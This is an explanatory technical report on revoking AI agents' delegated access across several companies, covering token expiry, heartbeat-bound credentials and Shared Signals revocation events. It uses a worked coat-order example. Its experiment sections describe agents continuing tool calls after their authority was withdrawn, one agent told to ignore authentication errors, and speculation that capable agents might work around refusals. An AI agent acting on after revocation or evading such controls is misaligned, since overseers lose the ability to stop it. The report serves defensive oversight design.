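A more recent proposal, *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), lets one company ask another to revoke tokens that the first company has never seen. A security tool or an identity provider can send an authorization server a request to revoke all of a person's tokens, identifying the person by email address, for example. If Alder's buyers sign in to Birch through Alder's identity provider, the provider could send Birch such a request about Nadia. Birch could verify the request with the same key it uses to verify her sign-ins.

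Birch's server would then have to revoke all of Nadia's active refresh tokens and make her sign in again before issuing new tokens. It should also invalidate her access tokens, but Parecki makes this optional because servers that issue self-contained tokens and keep no copies may have no practical way to do this.

This option creates a serious weakness in the coat order. If Birch follows the recommendation to give other companies' agents no refresh tokens, Alder's agent has none to revoke. Birch's server could then meet both of Parecki's firm requirements while the agent's access token keeps working until 10:30. The requirement to sign in again should at least keep the agent from using the 10:00 message to get another access token.

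According to Parecki, a server returns the code 204 when it accepts a revocation request, which means that revocation has begun but may not be complete. Finishing may take longer if the server stores its tokens in several places. The server can also return 204 without revoking any access tokens.

A caller can arrange to receive a separate notification once the authorization server has revoked all the person's tokens and enforced the new sign-in, but support for this notification is optional. Liu and colleagues point out that it covers only the issuer's side. The server doesn't need evidence from the services that accept the tokens before sending it, so Birch's authorization server could send it while a Birch service was still accepting a cached result.

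The request also works only at companies that recognize both the sender and the person. Cedar recognizes neither, since it has no ties to Alder and knows the order only by Birch's reference number. Parecki recommends that servers let each identity provider revoke tokens only for its own users, because anyone who misused the request could log out large numbers of people. If Cedar follows this advice, it should refuse a request from Alder.

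At Birch, however, the request is broader than Nadia needs. Because it can't be limited to one agent or task, it would end her access on all her devices and interrupt any other order she had in progress there. It would not affect her colleague's boot order.

Parecki submitted the draft as an individual, and it has no formal standing at the IETF. The version of 24 February 2026 expired at the end of August, according to the IETF's record. Alder could not expect a supplier to support it without a specific agreement.

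### What "revoke all" leaves out

Companies already offer customers buttons and commands that revoke many tokens at once. Each revokes only a particular set of tokens, and customers have to read the documentation closely to find out which ones remain valid.

Buildkite, whose service builds and tests software, describes one such control in *Revoke OAuth access for your organization*. During a suspected security incident, an administrator can revoke the organization's existing OAuth access and refresh tokens without contacting support. The revocation also covers connections made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI agents to tools. Revocation runs in the background, and the affected integrations stop working until users authorize them again.

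The control doesn't affect personal API tokens, browser sessions, access to other organizations, or the tokens used by Buildkite's own "agents", which are programs that run builds. It also doesn't affect OAuth tokens that Buildkite issued without a refresh token. Alder's agent would hold that kind of token at Birch, so if Birch had a similar control, an administrator there could use it, see integrations fail, and reasonably but wrongly conclude that Alder's agent had lost its access.

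Authorizations that users grant after the administrator confirms the action also remain valid. That is sensible, because people need to reconnect their tools, but the control therefore removes permissions without preventing anyone from granting them again. South says that when a company has retired an agent or suspects it has been compromised, the company should delete the agent's identity in every connected system as well as revoking its current credentials. That would go too far for Nadia, because she still wants the agent to buy 400 coats.

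A single revocation can also affect several users. Redpanda's *rpk ai oauth-client revoke-tokens* (2026) documents a command for its AI gateway, a service that stands between agents and the systems they use. The command revokes every refresh token the gateway has issued for one application, regardless of user. If Alder ran its agents through such a gateway, stopping the purchasing agent this way would also force Nadia's colleague to sign in again. Access tokens already in use may keep working until they expire.

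Elastic's *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection* explains how to revoke either one user's connection or a whole application with all its connections. Elastic says either action immediately cuts off an outside AI application's use of its tools. But Elastic warns in a preview version of its documentation that removing someone from the company's identity provider does not revoke that person's connections, so an administrator has to revoke them by hand. If Nadia left Alder, a connection she had approved could therefore keep working after her account was gone.

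Some providers are making their controls narrower. Until August 2026, GitHub's emergency controls acted on all of a user's credentials at once. Administrators can now choose a single type of credential, such as OAuth app tokens, according to GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026). They must also choose between revoking a credential's single sign-on authorization, which removes its access to the organization's protected resources, and deleting the credential altogether. They can delete credentials only for user accounts that the enterprise manages.

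Narrower controls help an overseer avoid disrupting other people's work, but they also give her more chances to pick the wrong control. During an incident, she has to know whether the agent is using an OAuth token, a personal token or a key. An engineer could look up which kind Cedar's agent uses at Alder, but nobody at Alder can look up which kind it uses at the carrier.

### Nadia's revocation, hop by hop

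Suppose all four companies use JWTs and check them locally, nobody renews or replaces a token, and Alder's software doesn't contact Birch. When Nadia acts, Cedar's agent has spent a few minutes comparing trucks but hasn't booked one.

| Time | Company | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:10 | Alder | Nadia notices the mistake | All four access tokens are valid |
| 10:11 | Alder | Nadia withdraws the agent's grant | Alder's server revokes its access and refresh tokens and stops signing messages to Birch |
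| 10:12 | Alder | The purchasing agent sends the ordering system another request | The ordering system accepts it, because the signature and expiry time are in order |
| 10:13 | The carrier | Cedar's agent books the truck | The carrier accepts the booking under its own valid token |
| 10:30 | Birch | The Birch token expires | Alder's agent can't use it to call Birch's agent, and Birch's agent can't exchange it |
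| 10:55 | Alder | The first access token expires | The ordering system starts refusing the purchasing agent |
| 11:05 | Cedar | The Cedar token expires | Birch's agent can't use it to send Cedar's agent more work |
| 11:08 | The carrier | The carrier's token expires | Cedar's agent can't use it to book or change a truck |

With opaque tokens and a fresh lookup on every request, Alder's ordering system would refuse the purchasing agent at 10:12 instead of accepting its request. The carrier would still accept the booking a minute later.

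A cancellation sent at 10:11 might have prevented the booking if Birch's agent had passed it to Cedar's agent within two minutes and Cedar's agent had acted on it. Revocation could have prevented the booking only if someone had also revoked the carrier's token before 10:13 and the booking interface had checked for the change. Under the 2013 standard, Cedar's freight agent is the only client that can request that the carrier's token be revoked. The carrier can also revoke it on its own initiative, but by 10:13 nobody had given it a reason to.

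## Can short-lived tokens replace revocation?

The token that Cedar's agent holds expires at 11:08, and the carrier's booking interface stops accepting it. This happens even though the carrier has received no message about the coat order and nobody there has heard of Nadia. If the token had expired at 10:12, the agent could not have booked the truck a minute later. Giving every token a life of a few minutes might therefore seem to make revocation unnecessary.

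### The case for expiry

Revocation works only if the service that is about to act learns of it. An expiry time is in the token itself, so the service needs only a clock to apply it. This matters most when communication fails. Liu and colleagues point out that no asynchronous protocol can make an unreachable server learn of a revocation. That server will still refuse an expired token, and so will a server whose owner ignores every request from Alder.

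Expiry also works without anyone knowing who holds the tokens. Tokens held by freight companies Nadia has never heard of expire like the rest. If she knows the rules on lifetimes in advance, she may also know the latest time anyone can use those tokens, without waiting for four companies to confirm it.

Kasselman and colleagues describe short-lived credentials as "an alternative to explicit revocation mechanisms". At each renewal, the system that issues an agent's credentials can recheck the agent, including its software, environment and current state, and refuse to renew them. Expiry is also easier to build than revocation. *Federated Computing as Code (FCaC)* (2026), a design for computing across organizations, has a prototype that enforces expiry and replaces signing keys, but it leaves early withdrawal of a delegation to future work.

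*Provable Authority* (2026), which proposes a protocol for checking who may act for whom, points out that an unexpired token may still rest on revoked authority. Short token lifetimes reduce the time this can last but don't eliminate it. The size of the reduction depends on how the new token's expiry is set each time an agent exchanges one company's token for another's.

### The residual window in the coat order

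*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual IETF draft, describes an agent that books a business trip across several companies, where each boundary "re-issues the token under local control", which can include control of the expiry time. Suppose that every token lasts 60 minutes from the moment a server issues it, and that Birch, Cedar and the carrier check only the incoming credential and their own records, so none of them learns of Nadia's decision.

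In the worst case, Birch's server issues a token to Alder's agent a moment before Nadia withdraws the grant, and the token lasts until minute 60. Just before it expires, Birch's agent exchanges it for a token from Cedar's server that lasts until about minute 120. Cedar's agent then exchanges that token, just before it expires, for one from the carrier's server that lasts until about minute 180. Cedar's agent can therefore book a truck almost three hours after Nadia withdrew her permission, even though every company limits its tokens to one hour.

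Capped expiry, which means no token may expire later than the one it came from, prevents this buildup. *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)* (Yakung, 2026), an individual IETF draft, proposes credentials that follow this rule. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) includes the same rule in its definition of a delegated permission, as τᵢ₊₁ ≤ τᵢ, where τ is the permission's "time-to-live". The cap has to apply to the clock time at which a token expires. If a company read the formula as a limit on duration, a new 60-minute token would satisfy it at every step, and the total would still be 180 minutes.

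With the cap, all the tokens in the worst case expire by minute 60. In the coat order, Cedar's and the carrier's tokens would expire at 10:30 along with Birch's, 19 minutes after Nadia's revocation. Without the cap, the carrier's token lasts 57 minutes after her revocation.

Refresh tokens can remove the time limit that short-lived tokens put on an agent's access. If Cedar's server gives Birch's agent a refresh token that depends only on Cedar's own records, the agent can renew its access for as long as Cedar honors that token, regardless of what expires at Alder or Birch.

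| Rule for new tokens | Longest window with 60-minute tokens | Longest window with 5-minute tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Each company starts a full new lifetime | 180 minutes | 15 minutes |
| No token outlasts the one it came from | 60 minutes | 5 minutes |
| A downstream company issues independent refresh tokens | No limit | No limit |

These figures assume that Alder's server stops issuing credentials the moment Nadia acts, that all clocks agree and that only three other companies issue tokens. A fourth would add another full lifetime to the uncapped total, as would Alder's own server if it checked only a token's signature and expiry time before exchanging it. The figures also assume that no server lets an agent swap a token for a fresh one of the same kind, because an agent could then keep its access indefinitely by swapping each token before it expired.

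The calculation's largest hidden assumption is that agents immediately use the signed messages that carry permission from one company to the next. In the sample values of Parecki and his coauthors, such a message is valid for 1,000 seconds. If agents held each of the three messages until the last second, the delay would add 50 minutes to the uncapped total, bringing it to 230 minutes with 60-minute tokens and 65 minutes with 5-minute tokens. With the 5-minute tokens, most of the window would come from the messages. A cap prevents this if it also covers the messages.

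A short-lived token's expiry only blocks new requests. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) notes that a token may already have started a job that never checks it again, and expiry does not stop work that a company has accepted.

### Who has to refuse renewal

Expiry stops an agent only if the agent can't get another token. At Alder, Nadia has withdrawn the grant, so the server rejects the purchasing agent's refresh token. At the other companies, the outcome depends on whether an agent has to go back up the delegation chain for a new token.

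Suppose no company gives refresh tokens to another company's agents. When the Cedar token expires, Birch's agent needs a new message from Birch's server, and to get one it must present a valid Birch token. That token came from Alder's agent, which can't supply a new one because Alder's server has stopped signing. Alder's refusal alone is therefore enough to end the agent's access to Cedar once the existing tokens expire, even if Birch and Cedar don't know about it.

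If Cedar's server instead renews access based on Birch's own account, Cedar has to refuse the renewal to stop the agent, and it has no reason to. The renewal checks that Kasselman and colleagues describe wouldn't give it one, because they concern the condition of the agent. Birch's agent may be running the right software in the right place, since the mistake is a number in Nadia's order.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a design in which agents hold no credentials of their own. A broker obtains a credential for each approved action, unless someone has revoked the approval in the meantime. Revoking the approval doesn't cancel a credential that the broker has already issued. The paper discusses an Amazon cloud credential that lasts 15 minutes, and the design relies on narrow permissions and other checks to limit what anyone could do with it in that time.

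### What short lifetimes cost

*SoK* (2024), a review of identity systems in which people hold their own credentials, describes the basic tradeoff. Credential lifetimes have to be short enough to end access in an acceptable time, but long enough that issuers don't spend their capacity on reissuing.

For the coat order, a full renewal replaces all seven credentials between Nadia's approval and the truck. That takes seven new credentials an hour with 60-minute tokens and 84 with 5-minute tokens. At the 5-minute rate, a thousand such orders running at once would need about 23 new credentials a second, spread over four companies' servers, which a large company could probably handle.

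Outages are a more serious problem, because expiry dependably stops agents when the network fails but stops legitimate work too. Suppose Birch's authorization server is down for ten minutes. If agents renew 60-minute tokens at evenly spread times, about a sixth of the tokens expire before the server recovers. With 5-minute tokens, all of them do, and every order that passes through Birch stops, including the correct order for boots. Under capped expiry, a failure at Alder has the same effect on everyone below it, because they can't renew without Alder.

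Capping also leaves the least time for the last agent in the chain. If Birch's agent contacts Cedar at 10:29 with a token that expires at 10:30, Cedar's agent has one minute to compare trucks and book one. To avoid this, Alder's agent would have to obtain a fresh Birch token and send it on while the work was in progress, so it would have to keep running for as long as any agent below it needed access.

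Short-lived tokens are awkward for long tasks such as watching coat prices overnight. Twelve hours of 5-minute tokens would mean 144 renewals, and one failure could end the watch. The easy remedy is for each company to issue a refresh token. If those refresh tokens don't depend on Alder's grant, the watch becomes more reliable but the residual window no longer has any limit, even though each access token still expires after 5 minutes.

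### Credentials that need a heartbeat

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes keeping the long-lived credential but making it useless without regular proof that the delegating agent is still active. The delegating agent, or parent, signs a small message called a heartbeat every few seconds. Each heartbeat contains a number derived from the current time. The agent that received the work, or child, must include a recent heartbeat whenever it authenticates.

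The service that receives the request sends the child a random challenge. The child signs the challenge together with the heartbeat, and the service checks both signatures. It also checks that the child's credential belongs with that parent's heartbeat key, and that the heartbeat is recent enough. The service needs only a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key for these checks. When an operator stops the parent, the heartbeats stop too, and every agent below it soon fails the check, even if no stop message reaches the agents or the services.

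The longest possible window is the maximum age of a heartbeat, plus the interval between heartbeats, plus the difference between the clocks. Deochake recommends an interval of 10 seconds and tests it with a maximum age of 30 seconds, which gives 40 seconds when the clocks agree. He measured 39.2 seconds with those settings. He calls this a 90-fold improvement on OAuth, compared with a token that lasts an hour. Compared with a 5-minute token, it would be 7.5-fold.

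In a test with real language models, Deochake had five agents make continuous tool calls, then killed the program directing them. With ordinary OAuth tokens, the agents made 175 more calls in the 44.7 seconds he reports, and their tokens had almost an hour left. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. The agents made about four calls a second in both cases, so heartbeats changed only how long they could continue. At that rate, the recommended settings would allow about 160 calls in the worst case.

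In another test, with 49 agents on four levels, Deochake killed the top agent, and the other 48 lost access within 16 seconds, under the 20-second limit. In a smaller test with three levels, the lowest agent lost access after 8.16 seconds, slightly over the 8 seconds the formula allowed. He also told an agent to ignore authentication errors and carry on. It made ten more attempts, all of which failed.

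The drawbacks resemble those of very short tokens. In a simulation, services refused 0.15% of legitimate attempts when 10% of heartbeats went missing, and 1.24% when 30% did. If heartbeats stop arriving, every healthy agent freezes after 40 seconds, which Deochake considers unacceptable for critical work. A parent can issue heartbeats in advance to cover an interruption, but agents may then be able to use them after a stop. A service whose clock runs 30 seconds slow extends the 40-second window to 70 seconds. Someone who steals the parent's signing key can produce heartbeats indefinitely, and the only remedy is to revoke the key by telling every service to reject it.

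In the coat order, Nadia could stop the heartbeats at 10:11, and the carrier would refuse Cedar's agent before 10:12, in time to prevent the booking. But the carrier would need the heartbeat key of Alder's agent, and it has no relationship with Alder. Birch would have a stronger reason to object, because in Deochake's design the parent generates the child's private key, so Alder's agent could impersonate Birch's. This arrangement is reasonable when one company runs every agent, as in his experiments, but hard to imagine between a retailer and its wholesaler.

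The design has two further weaknesses. Deochake says a parent can cut off one child by no longer sending it heartbeats. However, all of a parent's children use the same heartbeat, so the excluded agent could continue if a sibling passed it a copy. He also suggests letting OAuth tokens last 24 hours, since the design relies on the heartbeat for revocation. Services commonly ignore token fields they don't recognize, so a company that hadn't installed the heartbeat check could accept such a token for the full 24 hours.

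*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) discusses heartbeats as an efficient way to cut off an agent's descendants, provided the assumptions about clocks and timing hold.

### Limiting the number of uses

Every mechanism so far limits how long an agent can act, but a fast agent can do a lot in a short time. South calls expiry "ill-suited for high-velocity agents" and suggests limiting the number of operations a credential permits. If Cedar's agent could book one truck a second, it could book 300 trucks with a 5-minute token, but only one with a single-booking token, however long that token lasted.

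*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compared the two kinds of limit in a simulation. One agent made 100 calls per tick, the simulation's unit of time, and lost its authority at the start. It made 6,000 unauthorized calls when its credential lasted 60 ticks, 500 when a revocation message took five ticks to arrive, and 50 when its credential was limited to 50 uses. These results follow arithmetically from the setup (100 × 60, for instance), as Parakhin acknowledges, so they illustrate the principle but don't test it on a real system.

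The advantage of use limits over expiry depends on how fast the agents work. In another of Parakhin's scenarios, ten slower agents worked in a chain and their credentials had 20 ticks left when the revocation came. Expiry allowed about 30 unauthorized operations on average, and a limit of 60 uses per credential allowed about 32. Use limits also require agents to get a new credential each time they reach the limit, which happens on 2% of operations with a limit of 50 uses and 10% with a limit of ten.

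A use limit controls how often an agent acts, which is only loosely related to how much harm it does. Parakhin concedes that a hostile agent could use its permitted actions for the most damaging operations available. Nadia's problem involves one order and one truck, so a limit of one would have allowed both.

Limiting each credential separately also doesn't limit the task as a whole. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes two purchasing agents that may each buy one item. Both obey their limits, but together they buy two. If Nadia's task needs only one truck, but Birch's agent has engaged two freight companies, each allowed one booking, Alder could pay for two trucks. To prevent that, the companies would need a shared record of how much of the allowance remains. Checking the record and reserving a use would have to be a single step, or two agents could both take the last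 remaining use.

Even one agent can act twice on one permission. If the carrier's reply gets lost, Cedar's agent can't tell whether the booking succeeded and may try again. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) therefore distinguishes how many uses a system issues, how many it lets through, and how many effects result. To limit the effects, the receiving service must recognize a repeated request by a stable identifier and carry it out only once. So a reliable use limit depends on records at the carrier, and a limit on the whole task depends on records that all the companies can reach, while expiry was attractive because it needed neither.

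### The lesson of web certificates

Websites have had a similar problem for much longer. A website's certificate, which a certificate authority issues for a fixed period, lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real site. If someone steals the site's private key, the authority can revoke the certificate, but browsers then have to learn that it was revoked. Browsers that checked with the authority and got no response usually loaded the page anyway, because otherwise a failure at the authority would have cut people off from working sites. An attacker who could intercept the connection could often block the check too, so it tended to fail during the attacks it was meant to stop.

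The industry has moved toward shorter certificate lifetimes. In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum (2025), a body of certificate authorities and browser makers, adopted a plan to reduce the maximum from 398 days to 47. Of 30 certificate issuers, 25 voted in favor (Zacharopoulos, 2025, *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3*). Helme gives the schedule in *shorter certificates are coming*.

| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime |
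|---|---|
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

Hicks reports in *47-Day TLS Certificates* that the 200-day limit took effect on schedule. The plan also reduces how long an authority can rely on an old check that the applicant controlled the website's domain, from 398 days to eventually 10. Without this change, an authority could keep issuing short-lived certificates based on stale evidence, much as Cedar's server might keep renewing tokens for Birch's agent.

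The precedent supports using expiry as a backstop, but it applies poorly to the coat order. Even a 47-day certificate lifetime is too long for someone who has two minutes to act. A certificate authority can also check who controls a domain, but Cedar has no way to check whether Nadia still wants 4,000 coats. And a website can't pass on its authority by exchanging its certificate for one issued to another company with a fresh lifetime.

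Browser makers can also enforce the limit on everyone. Stanford University IT's *Certificates limited to 199-day expirations* warns that most major browsers flag sites with longer-lasting certificates as insecure, or soon will, so a site that ignores the limit risks losing visitors. But if the carrier issues tokens that last 24 hours, its bookings continue as usual, and Alder bears the risk of the long window.

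## Can a revocation signal reach other companies in time?

At 10:11, Alder's authorization server has recorded that Nadia withdrew her permission, but the carrier's server has not. Cedar's agent will book the truck at 10:13. A revocation signal is a signed message telling another system that someone has revoked a session, token or grant. If one reached the carrier within two minutes, the carrier could refuse the booking, however long its tokens last.

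In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation approved three specifications for such signals. Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing* describes them as the first global standards of their kind. They took more than six years of work, according to Tulshibagwale (2025) in *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications*.

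### Transmitters, receivers and events

The main specification, *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025), defines how messages travel from a transmitter, which sends events, to a receiver, which gets them. A company can run both. Each event is a signed JWT that names its issuer, audience, subject and one type of event. The JWT grants no access. It must not contain an expiry time, which makes software less likely to mistake it for another kind of token.

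A transmitter can deliver events by push or poll. With push delivery, it sends each event to a web address the receiver has supplied. With poll delivery, the receiver requests any waiting events, so an event may not arrive until the next request.

The other two specifications are profiles that define event types. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) covers changes to a session in progress, such as "session revoked" or a change to a token's claims. Risk Incident Sharing and Coordination (RISC) covers changes to an account, such as "account disabled" after a hijacking. CAEP's "session revoked" fits Nadia's case better because nothing is wrong with her account.

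A company sends an event to report what has happened, and a Global Token Revocation request to ask another company to act on it. Tulshibagwale and colleagues leave it to each deployment whether to treat events as background information, as instructions that the receiver must enforce, or as something in between.

### From Alder to the carrier

Suppose all four companies have set up push delivery. Just after Nadia withdraws the grant, Alder's server creates a "session revoked" event with Alder as issuer, Birch as audience and Nadia's work email address as subject. It adds the time and a short reason for Birch's administrators, signs the event and sends it. Birch's receiver verifies the signature, stores the event and returns code 202 ("accepted").

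The receiver then matches the email address to Nadia's customer account and finds the token that Birch issued to Alder's agent. Birch's authorization server revokes it. Because Birch's services check JWTs locally, the receiver must also tell each of them to refuse the token, or they will accept it until 10:30.

Birch can't forward Alder's event to Cedar, because Cedar doesn't recognize Alder or Nadia. Birch's server has to create and sign a second event that uses Cedar's reference number for the order. Cedar's receiver then revokes the token that Birch's agent holds, and Cedar's server sends the carrier a third event with another reference number. The truck isn't stopped until the carrier's booking interface rejects the token that Cedar's agent holds.

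With three deliveries to complete in two minutes, each company has 40 seconds to receive an event, act on it and send the next. If the companies instead polled for events once a minute, the waits between polls alone could total three minutes.

### What must exist before the revocation

Each crossing needs a subscription, which the framework calls a stream. The receiver has to create it, so Alder can't force Birch to subscribe. Birch lists the event types it wants, and Alder's server sends the ones it supports. Some transmitters include every suitable subject from the start, while others include none until the receiver adds them. A transmitter may ignore a request to add someone and still return a success code, so Birch could believe it was subscribed to events about Nadia when it wasn't.

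Tulshibagwale and colleagues recommend, but don't require, that transmitters offer the interface receivers use to create and manage streams. A CAEP interoperability profile from the OpenID Foundation (2026) requires it.

Revocations may be rare, so a broken stream can look the same as a quiet one. The receiver can request a test event to check whether delivery works. It should do this periodically, because a transmitter may pause, disable or delete a stream if the receiver has been inactive for a while, and accepting pushed events doesn't count as activity. While a stream is paused, the transmitter should keep events for later but may drop some. It keeps none for a disabled stream.

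The two companies also need a shared way to identify what Nadia has revoked. Her email address would work, but it covers everything she does at Birch. The framework allows a narrower subject that combines a user with an application, so Alder could specify Nadia and the purchasing agent. But if Birch's software handled only users, it might ignore the application and end all of Nadia's sessions. Alder can prevent this by marking the application as critical, but Birch would then have to discard any event whose application it couldn't interpret, and the agent would keep its access.

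A more precise option identifies a single JWT by its issuer and serial number. Alder could identify the message it signed for Birch at 10:00. If Birch had recorded which token it issued in return for that message, it could revoke only that token.

Finally, the receiver has to act on the signal. Under the monitoring rules in the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, any participant, including an agent or a tool, may subscribe to Shared Signals events, but none has to. Those that receive an event should respond by reducing access, for example by ending sessions, discarding stored tokens or checking their policy again before continuing.

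Under the draft's two firm rules, recipients must enforce a revocation "without undue delay" and, after a notification arrives, must stop using stored tokens or decisions that are no longer valid. Both duties depend on receiving a signal, so a carrier that never subscribes breaks neither. The draft also doesn't define "undue delay" as a specific length of time, so a carrier that took ten minutes could argue that it had complied.

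The draft also leaves open how a signal should travel along a chain of companies. At the WIMSE working group's June meeting, according to the minutes (Stride and Richer, 2026, *WIMSE Interim*), one of the draft's editors presented Shared Signals, CAEP and RISC as a way to pass on changes in authorization without reinventing existing work. In the discussion, one participant asked the group to make sure the draft covered chains of agents, and another said it felt like a "shopping list of standards".

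### Delays in Microsoft's system

Microsoft runs a large system of this kind, continuous access evaluation, for services such as Exchange, Teams and SharePoint. When an administrator revokes all of a user's refresh tokens, Microsoft's identity service, Entra, sends an event to subscribing services. The next time an app presents an access token, Exchange checks both the token and whether it has received such an event. If it has, it refuses the token and returns a challenge that makes the app bypass its stored copy and go back to Entra, which asks the user to sign in again.

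In its documentation, Microsoft gives different delays for different changes.

| Change | Stated delay |
|---|---|
| An administrator disables an account, changes a password or revokes a user's refresh tokens | Near real time as a goal, but up to 15 minutes |
| A user moves outside the permitted network addresses | None |
| An administrator changes an access policy or a group's membership | Up to one day, or two hours for some policy updates |
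| An administrator restores a disabled user | Typically 15 minutes in SharePoint and Teams, 35 to 40 minutes in Exchange |

Based on the last row, in a system like this, if Birch disabled Nadia's account because of a false alarm, restoring access could take longer than cutting it off.

If each crossing in the coat order took 15 minutes, Birch would receive the signal at 10:26, Cedar at 10:41 and the carrier at 10:56. Their tokens expire at 10:30, 11:05 and 11:08, so the signals would arrive 4, 24 and 12 minutes before expiry. But the carrier would have accepted the booking 43 minutes before its signal arrived. Fifteen minutes is Microsoft's upper figure, and Microsoft controls both ends of the delivery. Unrelated companies might be faster or slower.

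Microsoft also tried shorter token lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable without removing the risk. It now lets tokens in these sessions last up to 28 hours instead of the usual one hour, because events can end access sooner. Microsoft says this doesn't weaken security, which is reasonable as long as the events arrive. But if a service misses one, a token that would have expired within the hour may work until the next day. Companies that can't be sure other companies' services will reliably receive these events would do better to keep tokens short and add signals. Access would then usually end when the signal arrived, or when the token expired if the signal was missed.

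The system covers little that resembles Birch's or Cedar's agent. It doesn't support guest accounts, the usual way to give outsiders access. For software identities, it works only on requests to Microsoft Graph, the company's main interface for programs, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*. There it recognizes when an administrator disables or deletes the identity, or when Microsoft's own software rates it as high risk. Microsoft's risk-based access policies for software identities exclude other vendors' cloud services and apps that serve several organizations, according to a related Microsoft document. Work on software identities continues, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) discusses an August 2026 post on instantly revoking the tokens that apps hold.

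### Delivered but not enforced

When Birch returns code 202, Alder knows that the event arrived, but not whether any of Birch's services now refuses the token. Liu and colleagues focused their 2026 study on this gap. They call the services that admit or refuse an agent's tool calls "gateways" and number the six stages of a revocation from C0 to C5.

| Stage | What has happened | Example in the coat order |
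|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | Alder's server withdraws the grant |
| C1 | The transmitter has queued a signed event | Alder's server saves the event for Birch |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged it | Birch's receiver returns 202 |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored it | Birch's receiver writes it to disk |
| C4 | Every gateway refuses the authority and has issued a receipt | Birch's services refuse the token |
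| C5 | No action takes effect through any gateway during a set period | Birch's agent arranges no further freight with the token |

They define completion with a formula:

Complete(e, W) = C0(e) ∧ ⋀ [C4(g, e) ∧ C5(g, e, W)], for every gateway g in G(e)

Here e is the revoked delegation, G(e) is the set of gateways that might accept it, W is the observation period, and ∧ means "and". C1, C2 and C3 don't appear because they show only progress.

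Liu and colleagues prove that nobody can tell from the stages up to C3 whether a revocation is complete. Two cases can have identical records through C3. In the first, every gateway starts refusing calls. In the second, the receiver stores the event but can't pass it to one gateway, which then lets a call through. Anyone who sees only the shared records has to give the same verdict in both cases. "Complete" would be wrong in the second case, and "not complete" would fail to confirm the revocation in the first. Telling the cases apart requires evidence from the gateways and of the effects, or a stronger guarantee, such as a firm limit on delivery time or gateways that refuse calls whenever they lack fresh confirmation, as services do in Deochake's heartbeat design.

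The proof follows almost directly from the definition of completion. It still matters in practice, because a faster or more reliable connection between Alder and Birch doesn't let Alder see what happens after Birch's receiver stores the event.

### The test with 16 hosts

Liu and colleagues measured the consequences on 16 machines rented in one Amazon cloud region. Eight were gateways, and two were receivers, each responsible for four gateways. The rest included a Keycloak authorization server and the file and database services that the gateways protected. Keycloak pushed real CAEP "session revoked" events.

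Each round used 225 calls, with 113 assigned to the first receiver's gateways and 112 to the second's. Of the 225 calls, 112 would create a file and 113 would add a row to a database. The researchers counted the resulting files and rows directly instead of relying on the gateways' replies.

Each round had three phases. In the normal delivery phase, a user logged out, the events reached the gateways, and the test program then tried all 225 calls. In the fault phase, a firewall rule blocked only the second receiver's traffic to its gateways. In the recovery phase, the researchers removed the rule and tried the calls again.

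Over 30 rounds, the gateways refused all 6,750 calls made after normal delivery and all 6,750 made after recovery. In the fault phase, the second receiver acknowledged and stored every event, but its four gateways still let through 112 of 225 calls (49.78%) in every round. All 3,360 calls let through over the 30 rounds took effect, leaving 1,680 files and 1,680 database rows. A second set of 16 machines gave the same totals.

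When revocation signals were delivered normally, a standard event from existing software blocked every call at eight gateways, with no change to the tokens. But the test program waited for the gateways to reach their expected state before it sent the calls, so the test didn't measure how many calls a fast agent could make while the signal was on its way. In Nadia's case, whether the truck gets booked depends on that delay.

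Two smaller tests narrowed down the cause. In the first, Liu and colleagues replaced their own gateway logic with a separate program, Open Policy Agent, on one machine. Again, 112 of 225 calls took effect when an update failed after the receiver had stored the event. In the second, poll delivery worked as well as push, but it couldn't repair the earlier push failure because Keycloak had already marked that event as delivered and no longer had it waiting. A company that adds polling as a backup needs a transmitter that keeps each event until the gateways have enforced it, or some other record that the gateways can read directly.

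### The test with a live agent

A language model may react to a refusal by trying another tool or giving up, and a fixed list of calls can't show this. Liu and colleagues therefore ran an existing test agent, based on gpt-4.1-mini, on ten file and database tasks. They paused the agent after its first tool call, triggered a real logout in Keycloak, waited for the events to arrive, and let the agent continue.

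After normal delivery, the agent made a total of 31 more calls across 17 of 20 runs. The gateways refused all 31, and nothing changed. When the receiver stored the event but didn't pass it on, the agent made 344 more calls across 18 of 20 runs. The gateways allowed all of them, and 145 changes to files or databases followed.

The agent averaged about two further calls per active run when its calls were refused and about 19 when they weren't, which suggests that refusals made it stop sooner. This evidence is weak because it comes from one small model that succeeded at only four of 60 tasks. More capable agents might try harder to get around refusals.

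### What the percentage means

The figure of 49.78% comes from how Liu and colleagues divided the calls. They gave the second receiver 112 of the 225 calls and then cut it off from all its gateways. If they had given it 20 calls, the figure would have been 8.9%. They state that it isn't a failure rate and that their study doesn't estimate how often receivers fail in this way.

They list other limits too. Keycloak's support for Shared Signals was experimental, and they wrote the receivers, most of the gateways and the software that matched a logout to an agent's authority themselves. One team controlled every machine. If four separate companies ran them, an engineer at Alder couldn't inspect Birch's gateways, so the fault would be harder to find.

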